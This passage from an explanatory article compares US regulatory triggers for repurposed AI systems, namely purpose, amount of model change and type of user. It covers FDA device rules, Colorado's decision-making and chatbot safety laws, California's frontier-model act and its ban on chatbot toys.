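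The FDA has since become less favourable to such tools. In its 2022 guidance on decision support, it treated software that issues time-critical alerts, including for sepsis, as a device. In April 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, as the first AI device of its kind. The 2026 revision relaxed enforcement for certain prediction software, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*, though time-critical use still counts against an exemption.

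FDA review wouldn't necessarily have revealed the problem. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the agency had authorised, and 93 of the summaries reported no evaluation at more than one site. The makers may have done more testing than the summaries disclosed, and in its current guidance the agency asks for test data from several sites. But a hospital that bought one of those 93 devices often had no published evidence that it worked anywhere except where the maker had tested it.

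### Colorado's new meaning for "substantial modification"

US law has no general equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Colorado came closest with a 2024 law that would have required companies using high-risk AI to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any "intentional and substantial modification". After a modification, they would also have had to state how far their use had departed from the developer's intended use. The law never took effect, and its replacement, signed in May 2026, also dropped the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026).

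The new law keeps the phrase but defines it by changes to the system's use rather than by risk. Under the 2024 law, a modification was substantial if it created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that materially alters the system's "intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted use".

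The law covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. If a company turns a general chat system into a CV-ranking tool and sells it, that company counts as the developer, rather than the one that built the chat system. The new developer has to tell customers about intended uses, kinds of training data and known limitations. It also has to notify them of material updates, including changes to model parameters or default settings that are likely to affect the results. The notice must come "within a reasonable time", which could be after the change. NEDA had no right to such notice when its supplier upgraded Tessa, though the law wouldn't cover a chatbot like Tessa, because it makes no decisions of this kind.

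The law doesn't require the developer to test the new tool, and a company that never checks for bias has no known limitation to disclose. Liability does give companies a reason to test, because developers and the companies that use their tools can both be liable under existing discrimination law, each according to its share of the fault. But a developer isn't liable under these provisions for a use it didn't intend, advertise or contract for, so an employer that bought a tool for ranking job applicants and used it for promotions would bear that risk itself.

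The exemptions are wide and include medical devices under FDA oversight and most non-employment decisions by health-care providers. A general chatbot is also exempt if its acceptable-use policy prohibits the covered decisions and nobody markets or configures it for them. As in the European Commission's draft guidelines, such a policy doesn't protect a company whose marketing contradicts it.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may come later. The attorney general published revised draft rules on 6 October and promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise isn't binding, and asked for a twelve-month grace period. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026*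 (2026), the state had also agreed, in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, not to enforce the old law or its replacement until a court rules on xAI's request to block enforcement.

California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They apply only where a system substantially replaces human judgment, and they generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception for tools that a business uses solely to assess applicants' ability to perform when making admission or hiring decisions, provided that the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Evidence that a tool works for hiring cashiers wouldn't obviously support the exception if the business began using it to hire accountants.

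### California's frontier-model law

California also has a law triggered by the amount of change to a model. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they release a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report lists intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

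The act doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers have to explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide, so each company largely sets its own standard. The act hardly affects companies that adapt a model. Later fine-tuning counts towards the model's total computing power, but a company becomes a frontier developer only if the computing power it uses itself reaches the act's threshold. One pass through the medical company's patient conversations would use about one 200-millionth of that amount.

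### Chatbots in toys

Neither law would have applied to FoloToy's Kumma bear. US toy safety rules require independent tests for physical hazards such as lead and small parts, but not for what a toy talks about. California chose to ban toys like Kumma temporarily. The Assembly voted 74 to 1 for Senate Bill 867 (LegiScan, *CA SB867*, 2026), and the governor approved it on 10 September 2026.

Until 1 January 2031, nobody may make or sell a toy in California that includes a "companion chatbot". Under the definitions reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), a toy is a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. Any one of the three is enough, so a product advertised to parents of toddlers is a toy even if the small print gives an age of 16. A companion chatbot gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over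 several interactions.

A manufacturer might argue that a toy with a memory as short as Miko 3's doesn't meet that last condition because it can't sustain a relationship. The ban doesn't cover tablet apps, since they aren't physical toys, but other Californian rules on companion chatbots and minors may cover them.

Supporters of the ban had a reason to distrust a single safety test, because updates can change a toy's behaviour after purchase, as the Californian advocacy group Children Now (2026) pointed out. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, cites the toys' discussions of sexual topics. However, the libertarian Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that the ban is too broad and would deny children potentially beneficial technology.

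Both have a point, because a toy that passed every test last month may fail after an update, but a ban treats Kumma, which did well when PIRG retested it in November, the same as toys that failed. A rule modelled on the FDA's change control plans could instead require a maker to repeat fixed tests with every new model. No US regulator has the authority and the staff to review such plans for toys, which may be the best argument for a temporary ban.

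Colorado took a middle course for chatbots in general. Its Chatbot Safety Act, also effective on 1 January 2027, requires operators to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a procedure for responding when users mention suicide. Operators must also send the state an annual report, which can include measures of how well the safeguards work, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. These measures might eventually provide the failure rates that companies that adapt models rarely publish.

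### Purpose, amount of change and type of user

American and European rules use three main triggers. Under the FDA's rules, Colorado's decision-making law and the EU's high-risk rules, the trigger is purpose. Under California's frontier law and the EU's one-third rule, it is how much the model has changed. Under the toy ban, it is who will use the product. The table applies each trigger on its own to five cases, measuring change by training compute.

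| Case | New purpose | Large change to the model | New type of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model fine-tuned to triage patients | Yes | No | Yes, if patients count as a type |
| Unchanged chat model in a teddy bear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Generative replies added to Tessa | No | Probably not | No |
| Much more heavily trained model in the same product | No | Yes | No |
| Epic's sepsis model in another hospital | No | No | No |

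A test based on a product's purpose catches the most cases of repurposing, and it works even when the model's weights haven't changed. But companies largely define the purpose themselves, and the test misses a product that changes while its purpose stays the same, as Tessa did. The FDA avoids the second problem with a separate trigger for technical changes that could significantly affect safety. That trigger would probably have caught Tessa's upgrade if Tessa had been a cleared device.

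The amount of training is easier to measure and harder to disguise but, like the one-third rule, it misses most harm to patients and children.

A trigger based on users protects people whom a trigger based on purpose can miss if the purpose is written in general terms. For example, "conversation" is the purpose of both an office assistant and a talking toy bear. But lawmakers have to name the group in advance. They have done so for children, and much less often for people with an eating disorder, who can't be identified by age.

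The sepsis model triggers none of the three. Its purpose, software and type of user were the same in Michigan as elsewhere, and only the patients, the records and the definition of sepsis differed. Even the FDA's combined rule doesn't require a new submission when a cleared device moves to another hospital within its indications, which leaves the hospital to find out whether the device works there.
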